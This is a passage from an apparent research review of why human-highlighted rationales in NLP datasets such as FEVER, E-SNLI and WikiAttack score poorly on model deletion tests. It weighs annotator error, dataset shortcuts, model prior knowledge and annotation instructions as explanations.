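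In the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can reliably report information they were attending to at the time, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem. Reports become inaccurate when an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, such as the position of a pair of stockings, because the person then has to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon also accept some reports made afterwards. If someone merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals, that is weak evidence that they did, but it is much better evidence if they immediately name specific goals that fit the rest of what they did.

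By this standard, some highlighting tasks should produce better reports than others. Zaidan and colleagues, in guidelines that Tan reprints, told annotators to highlight reasons as they noticed them, so the annotators had at least attended to the words they marked. An annotator who receives a finished text with its label and has to decide which words support it must rely much more on inference. Even highlighting while reading differs somewhat from thinking aloud, because the annotator has to filter out everything that isn't a reason, and Ericsson and Simon treat such filtering as an extra step that can alter a report.

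Their reply also applies only to what annotators mark. Annotators would still leave out anything that influenced them without their noticing, so a span could contain only genuine reasons and still be incomplete.

### Marking only the most striking words

Carton and colleagues blame the annotator for a low score in two examples. In the first, from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The Wikipedia excerpt first introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut studio album, and the next sentence begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The highlighted span leaves out the album title, and its sufficiency is 0.005.

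The annotation guidelines make it hard to call this an error. FEVER annotators selected whole sentences and had to judge whether those sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe or reject the claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *FEVER* that annotators could also use the Wikipedia page's title to work out what a word like "it" referred to, but the dataset did not record when they did so. An annotator on the album's own page could therefore follow the rules and select only the sentence with the date. In that case, the annotator would have used the title, but the dataset would not show it.

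The score is also far too low for a missing title to explain. A sufficiency of 0.005 means that the probability of "supports" fell by 0.995, from near certainty to almost zero. Since this version of FEVER has only two labels, the model became almost certain that the claim was false. The words "released on July 1, 1997" don't contradict a release in 1997, so a careful reader who didn't know what "it" referred to would be unsure, or would guess from the claim that it meant the album.

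The second example is a Wikipedia comment in which someone abuses another editor for deleting a page about a festival. The comment contains two insults, but the highlighted span covers only one. The span's sufficiency is 1.0, but its necessity is 0.001 because the other insult is redundant evidence, enough on its own for the model to recognise an attack.

The guidelines do support calling the span incomplete in this case. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, asked 40 undergraduates to highlight the parts of comments that they considered personal attacks. About four students read each comment, and the final span contains only the words that a majority marked. If all four marked one insult but only two marked another, the span would omit the second. The label also came from an earlier project with different annotators, so the students' spans are not reports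 of what led those annotators to the label.

Carton, Mei and Resnick provide better evidence than these two examples about what annotators leave out. They compared each student's highlighting with the majority vote of the others. On average, a student marked at least part of 69% of the phrases that the others had marked and missed the rest completely. Some of that is disagreement about what counts as an attack, since the students agreed only moderately on which comments contained one.

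But the students tended to highlight whole phrases, not just the most striking words. In a comment that told someone to get a job and ended in an insult, the majority marked the entire sentence. A simple program that mostly picked out offensive words such as "jerk" found only 12% of the words in the students' spans. If people marked only what stood out most, the program should have matched them far better.

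For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search, with no suggested time limit, for all possible evidence for 1% of the claims. The regular annotators, who had been advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, had found 72.36% of the evidence the experts found. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a report on a competition that used the dataset, describes the annotators' evidence as "often incomplete" and attributes this to a trade-off with speed. The organisers had people check further evidence that the competing systems found, and added it to the test set.

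Most of the worst omissions involved claims with abundant evidence. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert selected 34 sentences, mostly about individual films. Under the guidelines, annotators were to select only the first of several equally relevant entries in such a list. Such omissions make the span less necessary but don't make it insufficient.

Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 annotated claims themselves and found 91.2% correct. Only four had the wrong label. Most of the other errors were claims with the right label but too little evidence, which made up at most about 7% of the sample. Thorne and colleagues attribute the missing evidence to annotators' background knowledge. For the claim "David Beckham was with United", an annotator might accept a sentence about Beckham's debut for Manchester United, without any evidence that this is the United in question. Such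 cases are the most direct evidence that annotators leave out context they relied on, but they are too rare to explain widespread low scores.

None of these measurements counts missing negations or missing evidence against the label. Tan points out that a review can contain both praise and criticism, and that researchers often ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label. An annotator who leaves out the opposing words is then following the instructions. Annotators may habitually skip negations and opposing evidence that they should include, but the studies of personal attacks and factual claims provide no evidence that they do.

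### Careless work

The evidence for carelessness is more direct. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They hand-picked 100 short film-review texts and 100 commonsense multiple-choice questions, all with clear and correct answers. For each item, three workers saw the correct answer and had to mark the words that supported it, so they could not go wrong by misjudging the label.

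Chiang and Lee recruited separate groups of workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted. They warned workers that an annotation with no words marked would be rejected. On the common-sense questions, about 17% of annotations from the group with approval rates above 80% were still empty, compared with about 1.7% from the group with rates above 95%.

Chiang and Lee expected each item to take about 40 seconds. On the common-sense questions, the average time rose from 22 seconds in the group above 80% to 52 seconds in the group above 95%. The film reviews showed no such trend, and the group with the lowest threshold took longest, averaging 71 seconds, although about a third of its members spent less than 30 seconds on an item.

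A high approval rate did not guarantee good work. In all three groups, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word of a text, missed obvious evidence or seemed to choose words at random. Some workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification also produced consistently poor spans. Chiang and Lee found these cases by reading through the annotations and don't report how common they were, so the rate of empty answers is the only firm number. For their later experiments on the effect of different instructions, they selected reliable workers by hand.

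Careless spans lower the scores. Both normalised scores are 0 for an empty span, so if 17% of a dataset's spans were empty, its average would be about 17% lower than without them. At 1.7%, the effect would hardly be noticeable. Empty spans are also easy to detect and reject, whereas random spans can lower the scores without being noticed.

Carelessness probably does not explain much of the mismatch in the six datasets that Carton and colleagues tested. A trained team annotated FEVER, and students marked the spans for personal attacks, where a majority vote would often have removed individual lapses. Crowdworkers marked the E-SNLI spans, yet these had the highest necessity of all six datasets for RoBERTa. That is the opposite of what one would expect if careless workers were the main cause, although the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to settle the matter. Neither carelessness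 nor any other kind of misreporting can explain the mismatch in SST, because a program generated its spans.

### From the model's score to the annotator's reasons

Carton and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to tell from a low sufficiency score whether the annotator or the model is at fault. In one example from E-SNLI, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are good grounds for concluding that the sentences contradict each other. The sufficiency of this span is 0.002, even lower than the 0.005 of the album example. Carton and colleagues blame the model here, for not having learned that a person who is sitting is not lying down, but they blame the annotator in the album example. Since the scores are almost the same, the difference in blame comes entirely from their own reading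 of the two texts.

A high sufficiency score does not show that the annotator's report is accurate either. Suppose a reader labels a review negative because of its sarcastic tone, but highlights "horrendous" because it looks like a better reason. A model that associates "horrendous" with negative reviews will give the span a high score, even though the word did not decide the reader's label.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar argument about language models that give reasons for people's choices. Predicting a choice correctly and giving a plausible reason for it does not establish what produced the choice. For claims about which information a person used, Wang suggests evidence such as where the person looked, or whether the choice changes when some of the information is hidden. Nisbett and Wilson ran the second kind of test with the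 readers of *Rabbit, Run*, and researchers can do the same with labelled texts by showing readers only the highlighted span or only the rest.

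## The view that models decide on different grounds

A span can also score badly when the annotator chose well but the model's prediction depends on something else. The entailment pair about the man on the couch looks like a clear example. A person can judge the pair from the highlighted words "sits" and "laying", but their sufficiency for the model is only 0.002.

Its necessity, however, is 0.999, so the model did use the highlighted words. Deleting them lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 0.999, so the model of Carton and colleagues must have been almost certain of that label on the full pair. It gave the label a probability of at most about 0.002 from the two words alone, and at most about 0.001 without them. It needed "sits" and "laying" plus something the annotator left out, perhaps the repeated "man" and "couch" that tie the two sentences together. Carton and colleagues also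 report that this model leans strongly towards "neutral", although the three labels are equally common in the data, so it may have defaulted to "neutral" when given only two words.

The case that models decide on different grounds from people is stronger when necessity is low, because the model then makes the same prediction even after the human-highlighted evidence is removed. It might be using a shortcut, or it might have learned the answer during training.

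### Shortcuts in the data

The sentence pairs in E-SNLI come from SNLI, a 2015 dataset. Crowdworkers each read a photo caption, the premise, and wrote three sentences, or hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses without showing it the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% with a neural network. They tried ten datasets of this kind, and their network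 did better than guessing the most common label on six.

The workers' habits explain much of this. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that the person in it is asleep, or that nobody is there. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody", all contradictions. Workers often made a sentence neutral by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", so neutral hypotheses tend to be long. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos show dogs.

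Such a cue could make a good span unnecessary. In an invented example, the premise is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep beside a cat". An annotator highlights "plays guitar" and "asleep". Without those words, the pair reads "A man on a stage" and "The man is beside a cat", which a person would call neutral. A model that has learned to link "cat" with contradiction could still predict contradiction.

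Deletion tests will miss a shortcut that lies inside the highlighted span. "Asleep" is a valid reason for the label here, but it is also one of the words that predict contradiction on their own. If a model relied on "asleep" regardless of the premise, the span would still look both sufficient and necessary.

Fact-checking data have the same weakness. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. It chose the correct one of three labels 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a constant guess. Annotators had produced many of the false claims by altering true ones, and phrases such as "did not" and "failed to" signaled that they were false. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results for RoBERTa with two labels, a setting closer to the deletion tests of Carton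 and colleagues. Accuracy was 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence.

In those deletion tests, though, a FEVER shortcut would raise the scores, because the highlighted span always includes the claim. A model that read only the claim would make the same prediction from the span as from the full input. With the span deleted, it would make the same prediction as it does for an empty input. Both normalised scores would therefore be a perfect 1, even though the model had never used the evidence.

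Newer data have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high accuracy from hypotheses alone when language models, instead of crowdworkers, write the sentences. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest cues for contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

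These results show that a model could succeed by a shortcut, but it is harder to establish whether a model that sees both sentences does so. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had labelled incorrectly. Three of the best models of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too, and a model cannot get about 70% of them right by following cues that point to the wrong label.

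### Answers a model already knows

A language model can still use what it learned in training after a passage is deleted. If the text is about a famous basketball player, the model may name the player's team correctly with or without the highlighted sentence.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how often models answer correctly without enough evidence. They gave models questions and retrieved passages, and counted the passages as sufficient if they contained everything needed for a definite answer. They used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge sufficiency, after it had matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the passages were insufficient, leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly.

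Joren and colleagues think that prior knowledge explains most of these answers, but they found other causes. A yes-or-no question gives a model an even chance of guessing right. Sometimes the passages contain part of the necessary information and the model supplies the rest. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages say that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. When given insufficient passages, models also correctly answered questions they had failed without any passages, which recall alone cannot explain.

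How often models answer correctly from insufficient passages depends heavily on the questions. In a small set of difficult questions, five models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of those whose passages people had judged insufficient.

On the same set, models also failed in the opposite way, giving wrong answers when the passages were sufficient. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 25.4% for Gemma 27B, not counting the questions that the models declined to answer. Joren and colleagues trace some errors of this kind, across their datasets, to models failing to combine the necessary facts, which were in the passages. In other cases, the official answer disagreed with the passage. Text that is enough for a person is therefore not always enough for a model, although a wrong answer does not by itself show that the model ignored the text.

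Prior knowledge can explain why a span has low necessity but not why it has low sufficiency, because a model that already knows the answer should also give it when shown the span alone. If the question stays in the input and only the document is removed, such a model will be nearly as confident as before, so the null difference will be close to zero and the normalised scores will be unstable.

Researchers can test directly whether a model can answer from memory by asking the question without a document. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) includes this baseline for Llama and Qwen models because the claims may have appeared in their training data. Greater reasoning ability does not seem to make models rely more on the text. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) measured how much of each answer followed from the supplied text, and reasoning models had the lowest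 share. Prompting models to reason step by step did not raise the share either.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause by changing pretraining so that models memorise fewer facts about named people, places and things. The resulting models could recall almost no facts without a document and relied more on the evidence they were given. If recall makes human-highlighted spans unnecessary, those spans should be more necessary for these models than for ordinary models of the same size.

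### Words that satisfy a model but not a person

The evidence so far concerns predictions that stay the same without the words people highlighted. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked for the words a model needs to keep its prediction. Their method, input reduction, estimates how much the model's confidence would fall if each word were removed, then deletes the word that matters least. It repeats these steps for as long as the prediction stays the same, and tries several deletion orders to find the shortest input that keeps the prediction.

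The remnants were often one or two words long. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about Nikola Tesla. When the question was cut to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues also cut the SNLI hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The premise describes a man and woman dancing in the street, and the model still predicted "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71.

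To test whether people could use the reduced inputs, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They showed one group of crowdworkers the originals and another group the reduced versions. They had reduced only the question or the hypothesis, so both groups saw the whole passage, premise or photo.

| Task | People's score on the original | People's score on the remnant |
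|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Entailment pairs (% correct) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Neutral pairs (% correct) | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Contradiction pairs (% correct) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about a photo (% correct) | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model answered correctly on all of these remnants, because the method stops before the prediction changes. People did much worse on most tasks, and on entailment pairs they did worse than random guessing among three labels. But they scored nearly as well on neutral remnants as on the originals, and they still recognised most of the contradictions. When Feng and colleagues asked workers to choose between a remnant and the same number of randomly picked words, the workers split almost evenly on most tasks.

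So words can be sufficient for a model's prediction without being a reason any person would accept. But the model may not have relied on the word "did" to answer the original question. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about meaningless inputs. They trained the models further to be uncertain about remnants, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The remnant of the Tesla question grew from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can understand. If the models could stop answering from "did" without getting worse at full questions, they probably had not depended on it for those questions.

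A single deletion from another question is better evidence. The passage says that before the Super Bowl the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" A person who had to highlight the key word would surely choose "Broncos", since the question has two possible answers without it. Input reduction removed that word first, and the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence, so it did not need the team's name to choose Stanford over San Jose State. Strange wording can hardly explain this result, because the rest of the question was intact.

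### What moves the answers of newer models

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, ran deletion tests on whole documents with more recent models. The dataset contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, each with about nine web extracts. For 200 of the questions, Naphade removed one document at a time to find the one whose removal changed the answer's probability most. Asked to identify that document, Llama-3.1-70B was right on only 26% of the questions.

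A random choice among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance at identifying the most influential one. The score may also understate its ability. When several documents make the same point, removing any one of them changes little, and the "most influential" document may be only slightly more influential than the others.

Naphade's other experiments show more about what the answers were based on. In one, every added document opposed the answer the model had given without evidence. Some sets contained different documents, and others contained paraphrases of a single document.

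| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The models gave more weight to a point repeated in new words than to different documents supporting it, except when there were only one or two documents. A careful reader would do the opposite, since rewording a point adds little support for it and independent sources add more. Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original view if the document that agreed with it came first. Annotators cannot highlight repetition or position, so even a perfect set of highlighted passages would leave out part of what influenced these models. Brandl and Eberle's comparison of the words that people and models select also points to a difference, though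 a weaker one.

*Jevidence* compares such deletions with evidence that people marked. It removes one sentence, table row or similar unit at a time and uses the resulting deletion scores to train a small predictor. The predictor uses the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the text feeds into later processing. On most models tested, it was better at finding the human-marked evidence than the deletion scores were. It could often find that evidence even when the model's answer was wrong. The model's attention may therefore reflect the right passage even when that passage doesn't decide the answer.

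The two methods did about equally well where removing a single unit could change the model's prediction substantially. The deletion scores did worse when the text repeated its evidence, when unmarked units also contained evidence, or when the model could answer without relying on the text. Only in the last case is the model clearly deciding on grounds outside the document.

### Telling a shortcut from unmarked evidence

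The other two cases are the main objection to treating low necessity as proof of a shortcut. When the evidence is redundant, a model can ignore the highlighted words and still base its prediction on good evidence elsewhere in the text. Carton and colleagues allow that the highlighted span may have missed something relevant, or that the model may have learned a false association.

Even success on a partial input can be legitimate. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, their model correctly accepted that "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the context. Most people could do the same, because they know that experts are people and campaigns are not. In another dataset, the model seems to have used bad grammar as a cue. Of 50 sentences that it correctly labelled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those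 that it correctly labelled "entailed".

A better test is to change the evidence so that the correct label changes, while leaving the suspected shortcut in place. A model that uses the evidence will change its prediction, and one that uses the shortcut will not. Schuster and colleagues built such a test for FEVER by writing a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair. One set of four looks like this:

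| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | refuted | supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | supported | refuted |

Each claim is true in one column and false in the other, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than chance. Three models that scored 81% to 86% on the ordinary FEVER pairs scored 56% to 59% on the new ones. This is strong evidence that they were not comparing the claim with the evidence, but it doesn't show what they were doing instead. A model could fail on the Giants sentence because "did not" suggests a false claim, or because it has learned that Johnson played for the Lakers. Testing with invented names would distinguish these explanations, since a model cannot have learned facts about a person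 who does not exist.

The same kind of test gave a more favourable result for SNLI. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose pairs whose labels a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had predicted correctly, then rewrote each premise and kept the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they replaced a premise set in a green field with one in which an ox carries the girl across the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

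RoBERTa gave the new correct label for 76% to 90% of the pairs in five of the six possible label changes, but for only 42% in the sixth, from neutral to entailment. The word-counting model was right on 16% of all the edited pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that RoBERTa had learned to use the premise in many cases, although it could have done well on the data without it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in the prompt, and found that some models still rely on partial inputs, depending on the task and the data.

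These results matter for the human spans because E-SNLI uses the same sentence pairs, and Carton and colleagues tested the same type of model on them. Shortcuts probably decide some of the model's predictions on E-SNLI, but not most, which is consistent with the dataset's high necessity score for RoBERTa.

Film reviews need a more laborious version of the test, because changing one of five criticisms would leave a review negative, and a model that still predicted "negative" would be right. The experimenter would have to reverse every opinion, marked or unmarked, while keeping suspected shortcuts, such as the name of a director whose films usually get bad reviews. If the prediction then stayed negative, unmarked criticism could not be the reason.

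## The view that annotators were asked a different question

A pupil asked to show where a textbook gives the date of the first moon landing can point to one sentence. That sentence is a correct answer even if the pupil already knew the date or the book repeats it on other pages, because the teacher wanted a place to check the date, not to find out where the pupil learned it.

If highlighting works in the same way, annotators can follow their instructions and still produce spans that fail the deletion tests. Many annotators never made a judgement of their own, so they could not have misreported its causes. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed annotators the correct label along with each pair of sentences, and Chiang and Lee's workers also saw the correct answer before marking anything. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*,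 describe this as the usual practice. They had their own annotators choose a label first, partly because people easily make mistakes when explaining someone else's choice.

### Evidence for a reader

*Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi et al., 2020) defines evidence as information that lets people quickly verify a prediction. Given the phrase "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", a model may predict a negative review from the word "horror", because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres. No expert would mark that word as evidence, whereas "lacks cohesion" lets a reader confirm the label at once.

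Pruthi and colleagues hold that an explanation of a prediction is specific to the model, so there is no correct answer to compare it with. They say evidence depends only on the task, so people can mark it in advance. On this account, a highlighted span should be sufficient for a person to check the label. It need not be necessary, since one good passage is enough for that, and it need not match what any particular model relies on.

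Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, reach a similar position. Drawing on social science, they treat explanation as communication, a transfer of knowledge from one person to another that depends on context. A reader can take a highlight either as a summary, which comes before the decision and contains everything that informed it, or as evidence, which comes afterward and supports a decision that may also have drawn on other parts of the text.

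Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between evidence and summary concerns highlights that models produce, but it applies to human highlights too. Annotators who receive the label in advance can only be giving evidence for it. The three people who marked climate statements for Brandl and Eberle highlighted words first and judged the claim afterwards, so their highlights are closer to a summary.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect the highlighted text to be sufficient for the decision under either reading, but only the summary has to be complete. The communication account therefore explains low necessity much more easily than low sufficiency.

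On this view, low sufficiency need not be a fault when an explanation leaves out what the listener already knows. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank rather than not drinking, but not why he chose water over tea. Similarly, an annotator explaining why a pair of sentences is a contradiction rather than an entailment may mark only the words that decide between the two labels and omit the setting that both presuppose, so a model given only the marked words lacks that setting.

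### What the instructions lead one to expect

Tan compares the annotation instructions for a range of datasets and reprints many of them in full. A competent reader would form different expectations from different sets of instructions.

| Dataset | What annotators had to mark | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | the most important phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to | yes | no |
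| Reviews used by Sen and colleagues (2020) | all words that reflect the sentiment | usually | yes |
| WikiAttack | the sections they considered personal attacks | yes, if there is an attack | yes, if there is an attack |
| FEVER | sentences that alone give strong reason to believe or reject a claim | yes | no |
| SciFact, on scientific claims | a minimal set of sentences that settles the claim | yes | no |
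| Natural Questions, on web pages | the earliest passage that fully answers the question | yes | no |
| MultiRC | the sentences required to answer a question | yes | yes, unless other sentences repeat them |

The Movie annotators had to provide convincing support for the label, but Zaidan and colleagues told them not to go out of their way to mark everything. They could skim the plot summary, even if they might miss a reason. Given these instructions, we should not expect the rest of the review to be free of evidence.

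SciFact's rule is stricter but still doesn't guarantee that the highlighted spans are necessary for a model's prediction. Annotators had to drop any sentence that an evidence set could do without, so each remaining sentence is necessary within its set. However, one abstract may contain several such sets, and if one is deleted, a model that uses the others correctly will make the same prediction.

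The scores Carton and colleagues measured fit these expectations poorly, since the Movie spans were more necessary for RoBERTa than the WikiAttack spans. The instructions do not explain this ranking, though other differences between the datasets may hide some effect they had.

The instructions also do not explain low sufficiency. Evidence highlighted under any instruction in the table should be enough for a competent reader to recover the label, except for comments that contain no attack.

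### Labels that mean something is absent

One insult is enough to show that a comment contains a personal attack, but a reader has to check the whole comment to show that it contains none, because any sentence could contain one. The only span that could verify the label "harmless" is therefore the entire text. Highlighting all of it would be pointless, so annotators following the WikiAttack instructions should highlight nothing in a harmless comment.

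A correct annotator then gets the worst possible result, because an empty span scores 0 on both normalised measures. The person and the model may still decide the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a model can treat one class as the default and choose it whenever it finds no sign of the others, which is also how a person would recognise a harmless comment.

Researchers have dealt with such labels differently. Pruthi and colleagues used propaganda data in which sentences without propaganda have no marked words. Jakobsen and colleagues left neutral texts out of their sentiment data because they considered highlighting "ill-defined" for such texts. Their annotators could still judge a text neutral, so that nobody had to justify a sentiment they did not see.

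Kutlu and colleagues (2020), whose instructions Tan reprints, tried to get evidence that relevant content was absent. Their annotators judged whether a web page was relevant to a search query, and for an irrelevant page they had to copy some text showing that it had nothing to do with the query. If the query is about tax law, a sentence about football suggests that the page is irrelevant, but there could still be a paragraph on tax law further down. Annotators could also reply that the text had not helped them decide.

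Harmless comments in WikiAttack score as they do because they contain no attack to highlight. This explanation does not apply to SST or Movie, where both labels are based on opinions that annotators can highlight.

### E-SNLI's rules

Carton and colleagues expected E-SNLI spans to be complete because, as they describe it, annotators had to identify every relevant word. But in the dataset's own paper, Camburu and colleagues report asking for the words that annotators considered essential to the relationship between the two sentences, under rules that depended on the label. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) specifies these rules slightly more precisely.

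| Label | Words to highlight | What the written explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one in the premise; hypothesis optional | every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise |
| Contradiction | at least one in each sentence | at least one reason |
| Neutral | at least one in the hypothesis; none in the premise | at least one reason |

The written explanation was the main product. Annotators first highlighted words, then had to use at least half of them, spelled the same way, in a sentence explaining the label. Camburu and colleagues added the highlighting step to guide people towards good explanations and filter out bad ones.

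The rule for neutral pairs produces spans that are insufficient even for a person. In one pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing and a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The pair is neutral because the woman may not be the child's mother. An annotator could highlight "mother" and "daughter" in the hypothesis but not "woman" or "child" in the premise, and nobody could work out the label from "mother" and "daughter" alone. The raw sufficiency score may not reveal this problem, because Carton and colleagues' model leans towards "neutral" anyway. The same rules also make it possible to infer the label from the pattern of highlighting, which matters when a model trains on the spans.

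Camburu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to ignore the parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats word for word. This may explain why "man" and "couch" are unmarked in the pair about the man on the couch. The hypothesis repeats both words, and the model probably needed them. If so, the annotator did the task correctly, and the low sufficiency results from the instructions.

Some omissions did go against the instructions, which required complete explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 written explanations, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment pairs, 9.38% for contradiction pairs and 7.26% for neutral pairs. One reason was that annotators had an incentive to write little and often gave only one of the arguments that an entailment pair required.

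### Reasoning that no highlighted word contains

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that it is unfair to require highlights to be sufficient in tasks that need reasoning or common sense. One question in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions, is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The question doesn't state that people meet friends to enjoy themselves, so the reader has to supply that step whichever words are highlighted.

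Their experiment uses written explanations, which can state the missing step. They trained one model to predict the answer from a human explanation and the answer options, and another to do so with the original question or sentence pair as well. Both were versions of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters.

| Dataset | Accuracy from the explanation alone | Accuracy with the original input added |
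|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.63% | 80.84% |

Because the models were trained on explanations, unfamiliar input cannot explain the gap. On CoS-E, the human explanations were not sufficient on their own. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the much smaller gap on E-SNLI to its instructions, in which Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense without the original sentences.

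That would be good evidence that people give sufficient explanations when asked, but E-SNLI also has only three labels and far more training data. Its explanations often reveal the label by their form, too. For example, "Child does not imply daughter" plainly explains a neutral pair. A model could learn to predict the label from such phrases without using the reasoning.

The argument applies only partly to highlights. A highlight doesn't contain the missing step, but a reader can supply it from ordinary knowledge, and so can a model that has learned that people enjoy eating with friends. Given "hamburger with friends" and the three options, many current models would probably choose "have fun". If a model lacks the background knowledge, a low sufficiency score reflects that as well as the quality of the span.

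### Whether the wording changes what people mark

This view assumes that annotators respond to the exact wording of their instructions. Chiang and Lee tested this with their 100 film-review texts and 100 common-sense questions. Three of their hand-picked workers annotated each item under each of seven instructions.

Four of the instructions were vague. Annotators had to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more instructions combined the request for supporting parts with four worked examples, which showed either single key words or whole phrases. The last instruction was precise. Annotators had to mark a word if removing it would decrease their confidence in the answer.

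| Instruction | Film reviews: share highlighted | Common-sense questions: share highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 32% |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 43% |
| Parts that support | 32% | 30% |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 36% |
| Examples with key words | 36% | 33% |
| Examples with whole phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% |

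The removal instruction gave the shortest spans on both datasets. Only 10% of the marked words were function words such as "the", compared with 16% to 28% under the other instructions. On the film reviews, annotators given this instruction also agreed with each other the most, and the worked examples did not improve their agreement. Most of the findings about agreement did not hold for the common-sense questions. Chiang and Lee suspect that short texts and shared common sense made agreement easier there anyway.

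Chiang and Lee did not run the deletion tests on these spans, so the decisive comparison is missing. If the mismatch comes from the question annotators were asked, spans from the removal instruction should do better on those tests than spans from the vague instructions, given the same texts and model. The comparison would have to account for length, because deleting 21% of a text usually affects the prediction less than deleting 36%, whichever words are deleted.

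Even the removal instruction doesn't quite match the necessity test. Annotators considered one word at a time, while the test deletes the whole span. In "A wonderful story and a wonderful cast", removing either "wonderful" hardly lowers anyone's confidence, so an annotator who followed the instruction literally would mark neither, even though deleting both would remove all the praise. Matching the test would mean asking annotators for a set of words without which the label is no longer clear.

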